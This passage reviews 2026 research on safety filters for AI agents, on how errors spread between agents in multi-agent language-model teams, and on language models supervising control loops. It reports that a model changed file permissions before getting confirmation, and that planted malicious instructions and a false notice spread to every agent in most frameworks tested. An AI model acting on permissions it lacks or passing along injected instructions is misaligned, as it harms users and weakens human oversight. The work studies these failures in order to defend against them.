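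The table shows the results when each system did all the steering. The "privileged" policy received the car's exact state instead of text. The two "one-step" policies learned from a verdict on each action, from either the privileged policy or a language-model judge.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step, privileged verdicts | 81.9% | 16.2% |
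| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step, language-model verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The comparison with the GPT models is weak evidence of their general ability, because ReGuard had trained in this simulator and they had not. The GPT models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The one-step policies are a better comparison, because they started from the same small model as ReGuard and also trained on this task. Their results show that judging each action works well when the judge has the right answer, and much less well when it has to estimate it. ReGuard learned from simulated outcomes and needed no such judge.

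Pandya and colleagues then let other language models drive, with ReGuard intervening only when its monitor detected danger. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, that they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which has no equivalent for a real car at speed. LlamaGuard's success rate was no better than that of the unprotected models. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every model, although they had trained it with only one.

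Adding a good fallback policy to LlamaGuard barely helped, even though the same policy had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered the whole time. LlamaGuard checked only one step ahead, so it triggered the fallback too late. At the speed and turning radius given to the models, the car travels 5 meters per decision and can move sideways only about 1 meter in that distance, so the monitor has to intervene while the fallback still has room to turn.

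ReGuard's monitor had a related weakness. It approved 99% of the actions from which ReGuard's fallback could recover, but also 44% of those from which the fallback could not. Yet its judgments of whether a situation was safe agreed almost perfectly with those of the privileged policy. An expert driver could have escaped from some situations in which ReGuard crashed, so a monitor that estimates the best possible outcome overestimates what a weaker fallback can achieve.

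### Shopping and driver assistance

The shopping test was much smaller, with eight carts. The agent had to bring each cart below a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model from which ReGuard started succeeded with five, a difference too small to show that ReGuard's training helped.

In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by Llama-3.1-8B. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the test measured how well it persuaded the driver rather than how well it chose the action. When it gave advice at every step, the success rate was 84.9%, compared with 82.4% for the untrained model. When the driver was instructed to follow only urgent advice, the success rate was 53.3% with ReGuard and 42.9% with the untrained model.

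When ReGuard gave advice only if its monitor flagged danger, the ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% without advice to 64.2%, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The monitor triggered advice at 62% of the steps. Constant advice reduced failures further, to 15.1%, so the monitor may have flagged danger too late or not at all in some of the remaining failures.

### Where the guarantee can break

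An exact version of this filter would be safe by definition, because whenever V is not negative, the filter has an action available that keeps it from becoming negative. Pandya and colleagues do not claim this guarantee for ReGuard, because its Q is only an estimate. They suggest that statistical tests after training could bound the error, but they did not run any.

Even an exact filter prevents only the failures that somebody has specified. In the shopping test, the margin was the budget minus the cart total, so removing medicine counted as no less safe than removing chocolate. The designers could have caught this in the first step of STPA by listing the loss of a necessary item. They would then have had to express that loss as a number and retrain the guardrail, since each guardrail learns a fixed definition of failure.

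The text may also leave out something that matters. Suppose two users each have a balance of $500 and only one has rent due, but the page doesn't show upcoming payments. A monitor that reads the page must give both users the same answer. The $150 purchase has a value of −50 for the user who owes rent and 350 for the other. If half of such users owe rent, Pandya and colleagues' formula, which averages over what might happen next, gives 150. The filter would therefore approve the purchase, and half of the users would overdraw their accounts. Pandya and colleagues note that a version of the method can assume the worst case instead, but that version would block the purchase even for users who could afford it. Showing upcoming bills to the monitor would let the filter block the purchase only for users who owe rent.

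### A filter with a certified limit on risk

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give up some flexibility in exchange for a proof. They describe the agent's situation with a short list of true-or-false facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. Let R(k, s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps from situation s. Then

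R(k, s) = max over permitted actions a of [ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·R(k−1, s′) ],

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′. R is 1 if harm has already occurred. Because the formula takes the worst permitted action at each step, the limit applies to any language model behind the filter. An operator can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

The probabilities come from logs of earlier runs. Where the logs leave these uncertain, the method uses the most dangerous probabilities consistent with the logs. It then forbids actions until the calculated risk falls below a chosen limit. On a small grid where Baheri and Wei could compute the true risk, the certificate was correct for all 200 sets of logs they tried. With 12,000 logged runs, it certified an average risk of at most 7.4%, well above the true worst-case risk, which averaged 0.8%.

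They also tested the method in a simulated file system, using 4,000 runs by a scripted agent that never came close to causing harm. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as exact certified zero risk, because the runs contained no failures. The worst controller it permitted caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter prevented this while blocking only 4.2% of the combinations of situation and action. A simple rule against combinations that appeared fewer than ten times was equally safe but blocked 80.2%.

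Agents could sometimes still complete a task after a filter blocked one of their actions. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, tended to change file permissions before getting the required confirmation. When the filter blocked the change and prompted the model for another action, the model went back to get the confirmation. Its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% in a test where some runs contained planted malicious instructions.

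The proof's guarantee holds only if an engineer has listed every result that each action could have. Including a harmful result makes the filter very cautious. Suppose an action has one harmless and one harmful result, and the harmful one never occurred in 4,000 tries. If the method estimates 96 such cases together at 95% confidence, it must still allow for a 3.2% chance of harm each time the agent takes the action, or about 28% over ten steps. The proof also assumes that the agent can always stop safely, which is reasonable for an agent working in a file system but not for one driving a car.

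Finally, the listed facts have to include everything in the history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the result of an action still depended on the previous situation. With the full list, they found no such dependence in any of the 15 cases with enough data. When they deleted the fact recording whether the agent had confirmation, they found dependence in four of seven cases. This test can reveal a missing fact but can't prove that none is missing.

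The method can tolerate a small influence from unrecorded history, but this may mean a higher limit on total risk. If that history can change the probabilities of an action's results by half a percentage point, the limit may rise by up to 5 percentage points over ten steps. The file-system test allowed a total risk of 5%, so this small uncertainty could use up the whole allowance.

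## How errors spread between agents, December 2025 to November 2026

A safety filter checks the actions of one agent. Agents in a group also read one another's messages, so one agent's mistake can become a premise for the others. Starting in December 2025, several research teams tried to measure or predict when agents in a group correct such a mistake and when they build on it.

### What "error amplification" measures

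*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work alone and the software joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds. In a centralized team, an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work and checks the results) directs three others, which do not talk to one another. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but the other agents exchange some messages directly. The study tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks, and gave teams and single agents the same total reasoning budget.

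Kim and colleagues define two kinds of error amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Trace-level amplification is the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents, estimated from the tokens in the logs. The task-level values below follow from the average success rates.

| Architecture | Tasks solved | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
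|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues give a task-level range of about 1.1 to 1.3, so the factor of 17.2 does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often.

The factor of 17.2 is hard to interpret. Agents in an independent team never exchange messages, so a mistake can't pass from one to another, and the paper classifies none of these teams' errors as coordination failures. The factor can't be a ratio of total work either, because these teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute it to mistakes that go into the combined answer unchecked. The other teams also show amplification at the trace level, but by a third measure they made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single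 agent on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts success from properties of the model, the task and the team. Trace-level amplification had no clear relation to success (coefficient 0.014, p = 0.658). However, one related term was significant (p = 0.022): higher amplification was associated with lower success on tasks that a single agent already did well.

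The regression is weak evidence in either direction because it uses one amplification value per architecture across all benchmarks, so the 260 configurations contain only five different values. Overhead, redundancy and messages per turn also have one value per architecture. All four properties therefore change together, and a regression can hardly separate their effects.

The type of task made a much larger difference. On financial research, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% because the agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. On PlanCraft, which tests planning in Minecraft, the same architecture lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could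 already see, and a third to craft the wall. Some team failures therefore come from dividing up a simple task, without any error spreading.

### When a small error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a single false claim in the way that epidemiologists model a disease. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. An agent that relies on it recovers with probability δ per round, for example by checking a source. Each agent that relies on the claim has a probability β per round of passing it to any given reader. Then

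s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)·s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·[1 − Π(1 − β·s_j(t))],

where the product Π runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. The square bracket is the probability that at least one of them passes the claim on. If agent i reads two agents that both rely on the claim, and β = 0.3, it escapes both with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and adopts the claim with probability 0.51.

While the claim is still rare, all the probabilities are small and their products are negligible. The bracket is then roughly β times the sum of the s_j. Let A be the matrix with a 1 wherever agent i reads agent j, and a 0 elsewhere. The model becomes linear:

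s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)·I + β·A]·s(t),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. If ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the long-run growth factor is 1 − δ + β·ρ(A). It is above 1 exactly when

β·ρ(A) > δ.

A small error therefore grows if the adoption rate times the spectral radius of the communication graph exceeds the recovery rate.

In a group of n agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is n − 1, because each agent reads n − 1 others. Suppose β = 0.04 and δ = 0.1. With three agents, the growth factor is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, and the error slowly dies out. With five, it is 0.9 + 0.16 = 1.06, and the error grows. Each agent in the larger group has more sources from which to pick up the claim, although β is the same.

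### Why a one-way chain breaks the rule

In a one-way chain of n agents, each agent reads only the one before it. Multiplying by A moves the claim one place down the chain, and after n multiplications nothing is left, so every eigenvalue of A is 0. The growth factor is then 1 − δ, which is below 1 whenever the recovery rate δ is positive. By the threshold condition, an error in a chain therefore never grows, however gullible the agents are.

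The error can still reach all of them. The table compares a chain of five gullible agents (β = 0.9, δ = 0.1) with five skeptical agents that all read one another (β = 0.02, δ = 0.05). In each group, one agent starts with the false claim, and in the chain this is the first agent. The figures are the average share of agents that rely on the claim, calculated with the full model.

| Round | One-way chain, growth factor 0.90 | All read all, growth factor 1.03 |
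|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 21% |
| 3 | 64% | 22% |
| 4 | 79% | 22% |
| 5 | 82% | 23% |
| Long run | 0% | 37% |

The claim eventually disappears from the chain because no agent sends it back to the start. Once the first agent drops the claim, nothing can make it accept the claim again, and the same later becomes true of the second agent, then the third. But a typical workflow ends after a few rounds, when most agents still rely on the claim. The spectral radius describes only long-run behavior, as in the earlier example of a stable system whose error first grew tenfold.

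For example, Xie and colleagues connected five agents in a chain with four one-way links, so ρ(A) = 0. Their fit gives β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, which puts the chain below the threshold, yet the text they were tracking had reached 92% of the agents after five rounds.

### What the fits support

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ separately for each wiring, using 20 runs of five rounds. In the star wiring, a central agent exchanges messages with four others.

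| Wiring | Spectral radius | Adoption rate β | Recovery rate δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| All read all | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves were typically within about three or four percentage points of the observed coverage for these wirings. This is a modest result, because each fit adjusts two constants to match only four points. The fits also give every agent the same initial probability of adoption, so they do not test how the position of the first error matters.

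β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 depending on the wiring, so it reflects more than how susceptible the agents are. A value measured in one wiring can't be used to predict what happens in another.

The text in these runs was a random, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained that exact codeword, so the experiment measured copying. An agent had no reason to reject the codeword and no way to find out that it was false, which may explain why the recovery rates are close to zero.

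In another experiment, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's basic instructions. The notice reached every agent in five of the six agent frameworks they tried, even in some teams with a reviewer. An ordinary mistake in a message might spread less, because agents usually treat their basic instructions as authoritative.

In the two star-shaped frameworks, the notice spread much further when it started with the central agent than when it started with a worker. In LangGraph it reached 100% of the agents from the center and 9.7% from a worker, and in CrewAI it reached 100% and 15.9%. The center is also the worst place for an error in the linear model, but with three workers its weight is only 1.7 times a worker's, far below the observed ratios of about 10 and 6.

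### Checking the messages

Xie and colleagues' defense checks the messages between agents without changing which agents are connected. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender for rewriting. The operator chooses whether the program verifies all the remaining claims, only those from influential agents, or none. The program forwards unverified claims with a warning label and does not add them to the record.

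In tests with a planted false claim, 89% to 94% of final results were free of the claim, depending on the defense's setting. The share was about 2% without any defense and 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. Compared with the setting that used the fewest tokens per usable result, the strictest setting raised the share from 89% to 94% but used 2.7 times as many tokens per usable result.

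Detection alone did little to stop the claim. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking and rewriting, only 3.1% of results were free of it. Too much blocking can also leave few usable results. AGrail, an existing guardrail, kept the claim out of 79% of results, but only 11% of its runs produced a result that was both usable and free of the claim.

The threshold is again misleading for these runs. In the LangGraph team, the strictest setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04 and final coverage from 80% to 4%. But the fitted δ also fell, from 0.08 to 0, although the defense was supposed to raise it. With no recovery, any positive β exceeds the threshold, and the model predicts that the error would double about every ten rounds. The defense worked because the run ended before the error had spread far. Xie and colleagues describe their threshold ratio as a heuristic,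 not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Multiplying responses along the workflow

REPA directly predicts the effect of an error in a finite run. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run the same question twice, once normally and once with an added error. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It does this for four kinds of error, including factual errors and hallucinations. REPA uses many such pairs to estimate how strongly each agent's output responds to an error in its input, and how much of an earlier agent's error enters that input.

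REPA predicts the final error by multiplying these responses along each path through the workflow and adding the products. Suppose a writer passes on 0.9 of an error, a checker 0.5 and an editor 0.8. The editor reads both the writer's draft and the checker's version of it. The direct path contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the path through the checker contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The total is 1.08, so the final error is 8% larger than the original, even though every agent reduces the error it receives.

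For a whole workflow, let z be the added error, B the matrix that places it in the agents' inputs, M the matrix of the agents' responses, and W the matrix that carries errors from each output to later outputs. The predicted errors in all outputs are

x = (I + W + W² + … + W^L)·M·B·z,

where L is the number of links in the longest path, and W^k covers the paths with k links. If the workflow contains a feedback loop, REPA treats each call to an agent as a separate step, so an agent called three times appears three times. Every run then becomes a one-way network like the chain above. W always has spectral radius 0, the sum always ends, and the calculation needs no stability condition. It also gives no information about what would happen if the run continued beyond the steps included.

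Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows with three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. They used REPA to rank conditions by the size of the final error, then compared that ranking with the measured one. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the added error to the final error.

REPA predicted size only slightly better than the direct regression did, with an average error of about 0.23 compared with 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its advantage in ranking may come partly from extra information about where the error entered the workflow. The direct regression uses the same formula whether an error is given to a single agent or to all agents that read the shared input.

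An error given to one agent lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while the same error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27. A single agent's factual mistake therefore did far less damage than one might expect from the near-total spread of Xie and colleagues' codeword. Agents that can recognize a mistake have a chance to stop it, although the two experiments are not directly comparable because one measures wrong final answers and the other measures copied text.

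The measurements depend on the scoring model. In a separate check, its scores agreed well with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 for factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well for hallucinations (0.60). Yu and colleagues caution that the scores used for the prediction results came from an earlier procedure, so this check does not validate them.

They also used REPA to choose one agent to receive documents retrieved for the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Compared with giving the documents to every agent, it was 2 points less accurate on the 9-billion-parameter model and 4 points more accurate on the largest, with 55% to 60% as many tokens. On the third model, it lost more accuracy. The experiment shows a way to supply evidence with fewer tokens, but not that REPA stops errors from spreading,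 because the inputs contained no added errors. It also did not test giving the documents to a randomly chosen agent, which would have shown how much REPA's choice contributed.

REPA's fitted responses can't be negative, so adding a path to its formula can't lower the final error. If a checker persuades the editor to reject the writer's claim, the formula can show that benefit only as a smaller response by the editor to the writer, measured with the checker present. An engineer therefore can't use responses measured without a checker to predict the effect of adding one.

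### Agents that criticize one another

Signed networks allow negative influence. Javed (2026), in *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, represents each agent's opinion as a number x, the logarithm of the odds it gives to one of two answers. Zero means that the agent considers both equally likely. Support is a positive link and criticism a negative one. With links of strength 1, the opinions follow

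dx_i/dt = Σ(±x_j − x_i),

with a plus sign for each supporter j and a minus sign for each critic. A supporter pulls agent i toward its own opinion, and a critic pulls it toward the opposite of its own opinion.

Such a network is structurally balanced if every cycle has an even number of negative links. The agents then fall into two camps, with support inside each camp and criticism between them. If the network is also connected, the opinions can settle at two opposite values, a stable outcome in which the agents never agree. For example, two agents that criticize each other and start at 2 and 1 end at 0.5 and −0.5.

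If three agents each criticize the next in a circle, the number of negative links is odd. Javed concludes that their opinions must grow without limit or oscillate forever, and offers this as an explanation of endless debates. But under the paper's matrix equation, dx/dt = −L·x, every opinion decays to zero, because the eigenvalues of L for this circle (2 and 0.5 ± 0.87i) all have positive real parts. The agents end up agreeing only that both answers are equally likely. Javed's separate formula for a single agent is inconsistent with the matrix equation. It does produce unlimited growth, because it makes an agent's opinion reinforce itself whenever another agent criticizes it.

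The result also depends on whether a critic pushes an agent toward the opposite of the critic's opinion (the opposing model) or away from the critic's opinion (the repelling model). In the repelling model, two agents that criticize each other and start at 2 and 1 move apart without limit. *Adaptive Collective Decision-Making in Signed Networks* (2026) describes the two models as having contrasting effects, and notes that agreement is still possible when antagonism is weak enough compared with cooperation.

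Neither version describes a good critic, which would accept true statements and reject false ones. The sign of a link is fixed, so a negative link opposes both equally. The two-rate model of revision distinguishes them by using separate rates of change for right and wrong answers.

Experiments with language models support only part of the theory of agreement. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents did not follow the classical rule of averaging their neighbors' opinions. Disagreement still shrank exponentially, and it shrank more slowly in networks where the second-largest eigenvalue of the averaging matrix was larger, as theory predicts. The opinions the agents settled on depended strongly on biases from the models' training. Copies of one model may therefore share a mistake from the start, in which case their agreement is not evidence that they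 are right.

Language models also differ in how easily other agents influence them. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) reports that Claude and GPT agents changed their positions in response to others, while agents using some other models barely did. The agents that changed started each round from their latest position and gave almost no weight to their original one, so they had little tendency to return to it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) adds that mathematical models of influence with fixed weights don't account for how persuasive, dominant or wordy an agent is.

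### What carries over to current models

The mathematics applies to any model. An error can pass down a one-way chain whether the agents are weak or strong, and it has more routes in a group where every agent reads every other agent's output. The adoption and recovery rates, however, depend on the model, the type of error and the workflow.

Kim and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on a web research benchmark. With each model, either a centralized or a decentralized team did best. Independent teams again did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%), but slightly better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% against 36%) and Flash (36% against 34%). The regression wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three models. These models are also behind the frontier of late 2026.

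Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This would matter for current models, which exceed that level on many benchmarks. But the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because the term for this effect is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for all the results coming from only six benchmarks. The result that remains significant is that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well.

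False information can still mislead a group of more capable models. Yu and colleagues' largest model was the most accurate in every workflow before they added errors, but its teams' accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared input contained a false statement. This doesn't show that a stronger model accepts false claims more readily, because it has more accuracy to lose. A current model might notice more false claims, which would raise its recovery rate, but it might also follow other agents' instructions more reliably, including mistaken ones.

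Measuring these responses again for a new model is practical. In Yu and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of paired measurements from five to 100 reduced the variation in the estimates for each agent by about four-fifths. An engineer would have to repeat the measurements after changing the workflow, because the fitted adoption rates and REPA's responses are both specific to one arrangement of agents.

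## Language models inside control loops, 2026

The models of error spread in the previous section assume that the arrangement of agents stays fixed during a run. A language model that runs a physical process may change the arrangement during the run by retuning or replacing a controller, adding a forecasting tool or choosing a new target. In 2026, researchers began to calculate how much of this change a process can undergo and remain stable, and tried language models as supervisors of simulated and real plants.

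### Five levels of authority

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, March 2026) defines an AI system's agency as its authority to change parts of the control system during operation. A thermostat that runs for years without help has autonomy but no agency, because its rule never changes. The table gives the paper's five levels of agency, with examples for an agent that heats a greenhouse.

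| Level | What the agent may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | It sets the heater by a fixed formula |
| 2 | Its memory and the controller's parameters | It makes the heater respond more strongly after a cold night |
| 3 | Which controller or tool is in use, from a fixed list | It switches from an energy-saving controller to a fast one |
| 4 | How the components are connected | It inserts a weather forecast between the sensors and the controller |
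| 5 | The goal | It lowers the target temperature to save fuel |

Each level includes the powers of the levels below it. The order reflects how complicated the mathematics becomes, so a change at a higher level is not necessarily more dangerous. In a linear loop, a new fixed target temperature (level 5) only moves the equilibrium, while a stronger response (level 2) can make the loop unstable.

### Switching between two stable controllers

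At level 3, two controllers that each work well can fail when an agent alternates between them. In the earlier example, the first quantity keeps half its deviation and adds ten times the second's at each step, while the second's deviation halves. Another controller could produce the same behavior with the two quantities exchanged. Under either controller alone, every deviation eventually dies out. But if the agent switches at every step, a deviation of 1 in the second quantity becomes a deviation of 10 in the first, and then of about 100 in the second.

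The errors grow because each switch comes during the temporary growth that precedes the decay. They keep growing if each controller runs for seven steps or fewer before the next switch, and die out if each runs for eight or more. Eslami and Yu point out that an agent can cause this kind of instability even if it always picks the controller that looks best at the time.

### The stability budget

Eslami and Yu give each controller its own Lyapunov function V to find out how often an agent can safely switch controllers. If V falls at a rate of at least γ·V while the controller stays unchanged, then after a time T, V is at most e^(−γT) times its starting value.

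Three things can slow this decay. If the controller's parameters change at a rate of at most ρ, they add at most L_θ·ρ·V to the rate of change of V, where L_θ measures how sensitive V is to the parameters. Gradual changes of goal, at a rate of at most η, add at most L_d·η·V. Delays that total at most τ̄ add at most β·τ̄·V. The remaining decay rate is

λ = γ − L_θρ − L_dη − βτ̄.

A switch of controller can also raise V suddenly, because the new controller has a different Lyapunov function. For example, suppose the state is x = 1, y = 0. If the old function is x² + 4y² and the new one is 4x² + y², V jumps from 1 to 4 although the process itself has not moved. Let ν be the largest factor by which any switch can multiply V. If switches are on average τ apart, there are about T/τ of them in a time T, so

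V(T) ≤ C·ν^(T/τ)·e^(−λT)·V(0) = C·e^(−(λ − ln ν/τ)·T)·V(0),

where the constant C allows for an occasional burst of switches. V dies out if λ is greater than ln ν/τ. Reconnecting the components, at level 4, adds another term of the same form. With the subscript s for switches of controller and r for reconnections, the full condition is

γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + ln ν_s/τ_s + ln ν_r/τ_r.

Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget, because everything the agent does draws on the same decay rate γ.

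Suppose γ = 1.0, adaptation subtracts 0.2 from it, delay subtracts 0.3, and the agent neither changes the goal nor reconnects anything. That leaves 0.5 for switching. If a switch can raise V by up to 49% (ln ν = 0.4), then 0.4/τ must be below 0.5, so switches must average more than 0.8 time units apart. If slower answers double the delay term to 0.6, only 0.2 is left, and the average interval must exceed 2 time units. If the delay term is 0.8, nothing is left, and no interval satisfies the condition. The process might still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

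Several agents can together exceed the budget without any of them detecting it. If two agents each detect 0.5 remaining and each start something that uses 0.3, the total use exceeds γ. Eslami and Yu conclude that agents with separate responsibilities need either shared accounting or a supervisor that regulates all of them.

The theorem behind the full budget needs a correction. Its V includes the size of the parameters and goals, so V stays positive whenever they are fixed at nonzero values, but another condition of the theorem requires V to decay to zero then. Eslami and Yu's simpler theorem, which covers only adaptation and switching, avoids this contradiction because its V measures only the deviation of the process. Similarly redefining V in the full theorem to measure only the process and the agent's memory does not change the budget.

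Even the corrected theorem does not cover a change of setpoint, the target value given to a controller. Once the process has settled, V is 0. A new setpoint moves the equilibrium and immediately makes V positive, but 0 multiplied by any factor ν is still 0. A supervisor that changes setpoints therefore needs a different kind of guarantee, such as input-to-state stability.

### Dwell time and hysteresis

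Dwell time is how long a system must stay in one mode before it may switch to another. The simplest way to enforce it is a timer that blocks early switches. Eslami and Yu instead use hysteresis, with different thresholds for switching one way and for switching back.

Suppose the agent calculates a score that is positive when the first controller looks better and negative when the second does. If the score hovers around zero, an agent that chooses by its sign alone will switch constantly. With hysteresis, the agent changes to the first controller only when the score rises to h, and back to the second only when it falls to −h. The score has to move by 2h between switches, so if it changes by at most M per time unit, switches are at least 2h/M time units apart. In the example above, with M = 0.5, any h greater than 0.2 keeps them more than 0.8 time units apart.

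This proof requires the score to change smoothly with the state of the process. A language model's preference can reverse completely after one new sentence in its context, so there may be no finite M. In that case, hysteresis does not guarantee a minimum interval between switches, but a timer still does. However, a timer also keeps a poorly chosen controller running, and the budget assumes that every controller on the list can stabilize the process.

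### Simulations without a language model

Eslami and Yu tested their conditions on small linear systems in which simple formulas, rather than a language model, made the agent's decisions. For the case without adaptation or delay, they estimated γ = 0.609 per second and ν = 2.2, which gives a minimum average interval of ln 2.2/0.609 = 1.30 seconds. They report that the simulated system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. But the caption of their stability map gives the boundary as about 1.35 seconds, which would contradict a guarantee of stability above 1.30.

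The close match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Eslami and Yu took γ from matrices that leave out the delayed term in their equation. The equation as written keeps that term even when the delay is zero, and including it lowers the slower mode's decay rate to about 0.10 per second.

They then combined adaptation, delay and switching. The system settled when their effects on stability added up to 0.39, below the limit of 0.609, and diverged at 5.27. The second value is so far above the limit that it does not show where instability begins.

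With the same constants, including β = 2.5 per second squared, the delay limit is 0.24 seconds, so the theorem could not certify this system if it had to wait several seconds for each answer from a language model. The limit would be 24 seconds for an otherwise identical process that runs a hundred times more slowly.

### A slow supervisor over a fast controller

An alternative is to give the language model only slow decisions. Du and Chan recommend such a design in their September 2026 survey. A conventional controller with its own stability proof runs the process from moment to moment. Every few seconds or minutes, the language model chooses settings for the controller, such as a setpoint, a limit or an operating mode. The controller uses the latest settings until new ones arrive.

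Du and Chan compare the model's weaknesses with familiar problems in control over unreliable networks.

| Weakness of the language model | Counterpart in a network | Effect on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delay | The settings suit an earlier state |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost packet | The previous settings stay in force |
| Numbers written as tokens | Rounding | Only some values are available |
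| Wrong answer | Bounded disturbance | The controller follows unsuitable settings |

Engineers already have methods for proving stability despite delays, lost packets and rounding. A wrong answer from the language model is harder to handle than a missing one, because it replaces settings that may have been good. Du and Chan's design template requires an input-to-state stable fast loop, a limit on how much an error in the settings can change the control input (at most a fixed multiple of the error), and a bound on the error itself. They acknowledge that nobody can yet supply that last bound in general.

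The proposed bound is also only probabilistic, limiting the chance that an answer is wrong by more than a given amount. If this chance is 1% per call and errors are independent, a supervisor that answers every five minutes, or 288 times a day, has a 94% chance of making at least one such error each day. A process that runs continuously therefore needs both a low error rate per call and the ability to withstand an occasional large error.

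*LiFT-MPC* (Yi and Lestas, 2026) proves a stronger result for a narrower design. Its controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, applies the first step and plans again. It controls a linear system whose costs depend on a forecast, such as a forecast of electricity prices, and text can influence only that forecast. If forecast errors never change the control input by more than δ, the state ends up within a fixed multiple of δ of the best possible path.

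Yi and Lestas assume that such a δ exists, but their design helps ensure that it does. The correction to the forecast is a weighted sum of price patterns from earlier years, and in the theory, the weights stay within a fixed range. Even a complete misreading of the news could therefore change the input by only a limited amount.

Yi and Lestas tested the method on a simulated 200-megawatt-hour battery, using real electricity prices and news from New South Wales. Over 2023 and 2024, the battery earned A$0.56 million without the news and A$1.13 million with it. When the controller also adjusted the weights as each day's prices came in, earnings rose to A$2.59 million. With perfect knowledge of future prices, the battery would have earned A$56.8 million. They did not test the price-based adjustment without the news, so it is unclear how much of the larger gain came from text. The language component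 was a small encoder that converts text into numbers, not a model that writes answers. The proof does not account for the battery's limits on power and charge.

### Agents in process control

Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, give each agent an even narrower task. They start from advanced regulatory control, which builds a control system from simple linked loops. Industry has used this approach for almost 100 years, according to Skogestad (2025). They assign one language-model agent to each loop and give it the variable to control, that variable's setpoint and the loop's priority relative to the others.

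When agents disagree, a selector chooses the smallest or largest request by a fixed rule that the agents cannot change. In a barn, for example, one agent might request 30% fan speed to control the temperature while another requests 50% to remove moisture. A selector that takes the maximum would run the fans at 50%.

Nogueira and Skogestad tested the design on dairy barn ventilation in a four-day scenario with mixed seasonal weather. The agents used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, and made a decision every five minutes on a consumer graphics card without an internet connection. They recorded each control decision with a written reason, so that an operator can audit it. The agents were coordinated by a fixed set of rules in one version and by a slower Claude-based agent in another.

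This shows that a small local model can fill the role, but not that the agents ventilate a barn better than the ordinary loops they replace. The selectors also resolve conflicts but don't correct errors. If the moisture agent mistakenly requests 100%, the maximum selector passes the request on. If both agents' requests are too low, the selector can only pass on the higher one.

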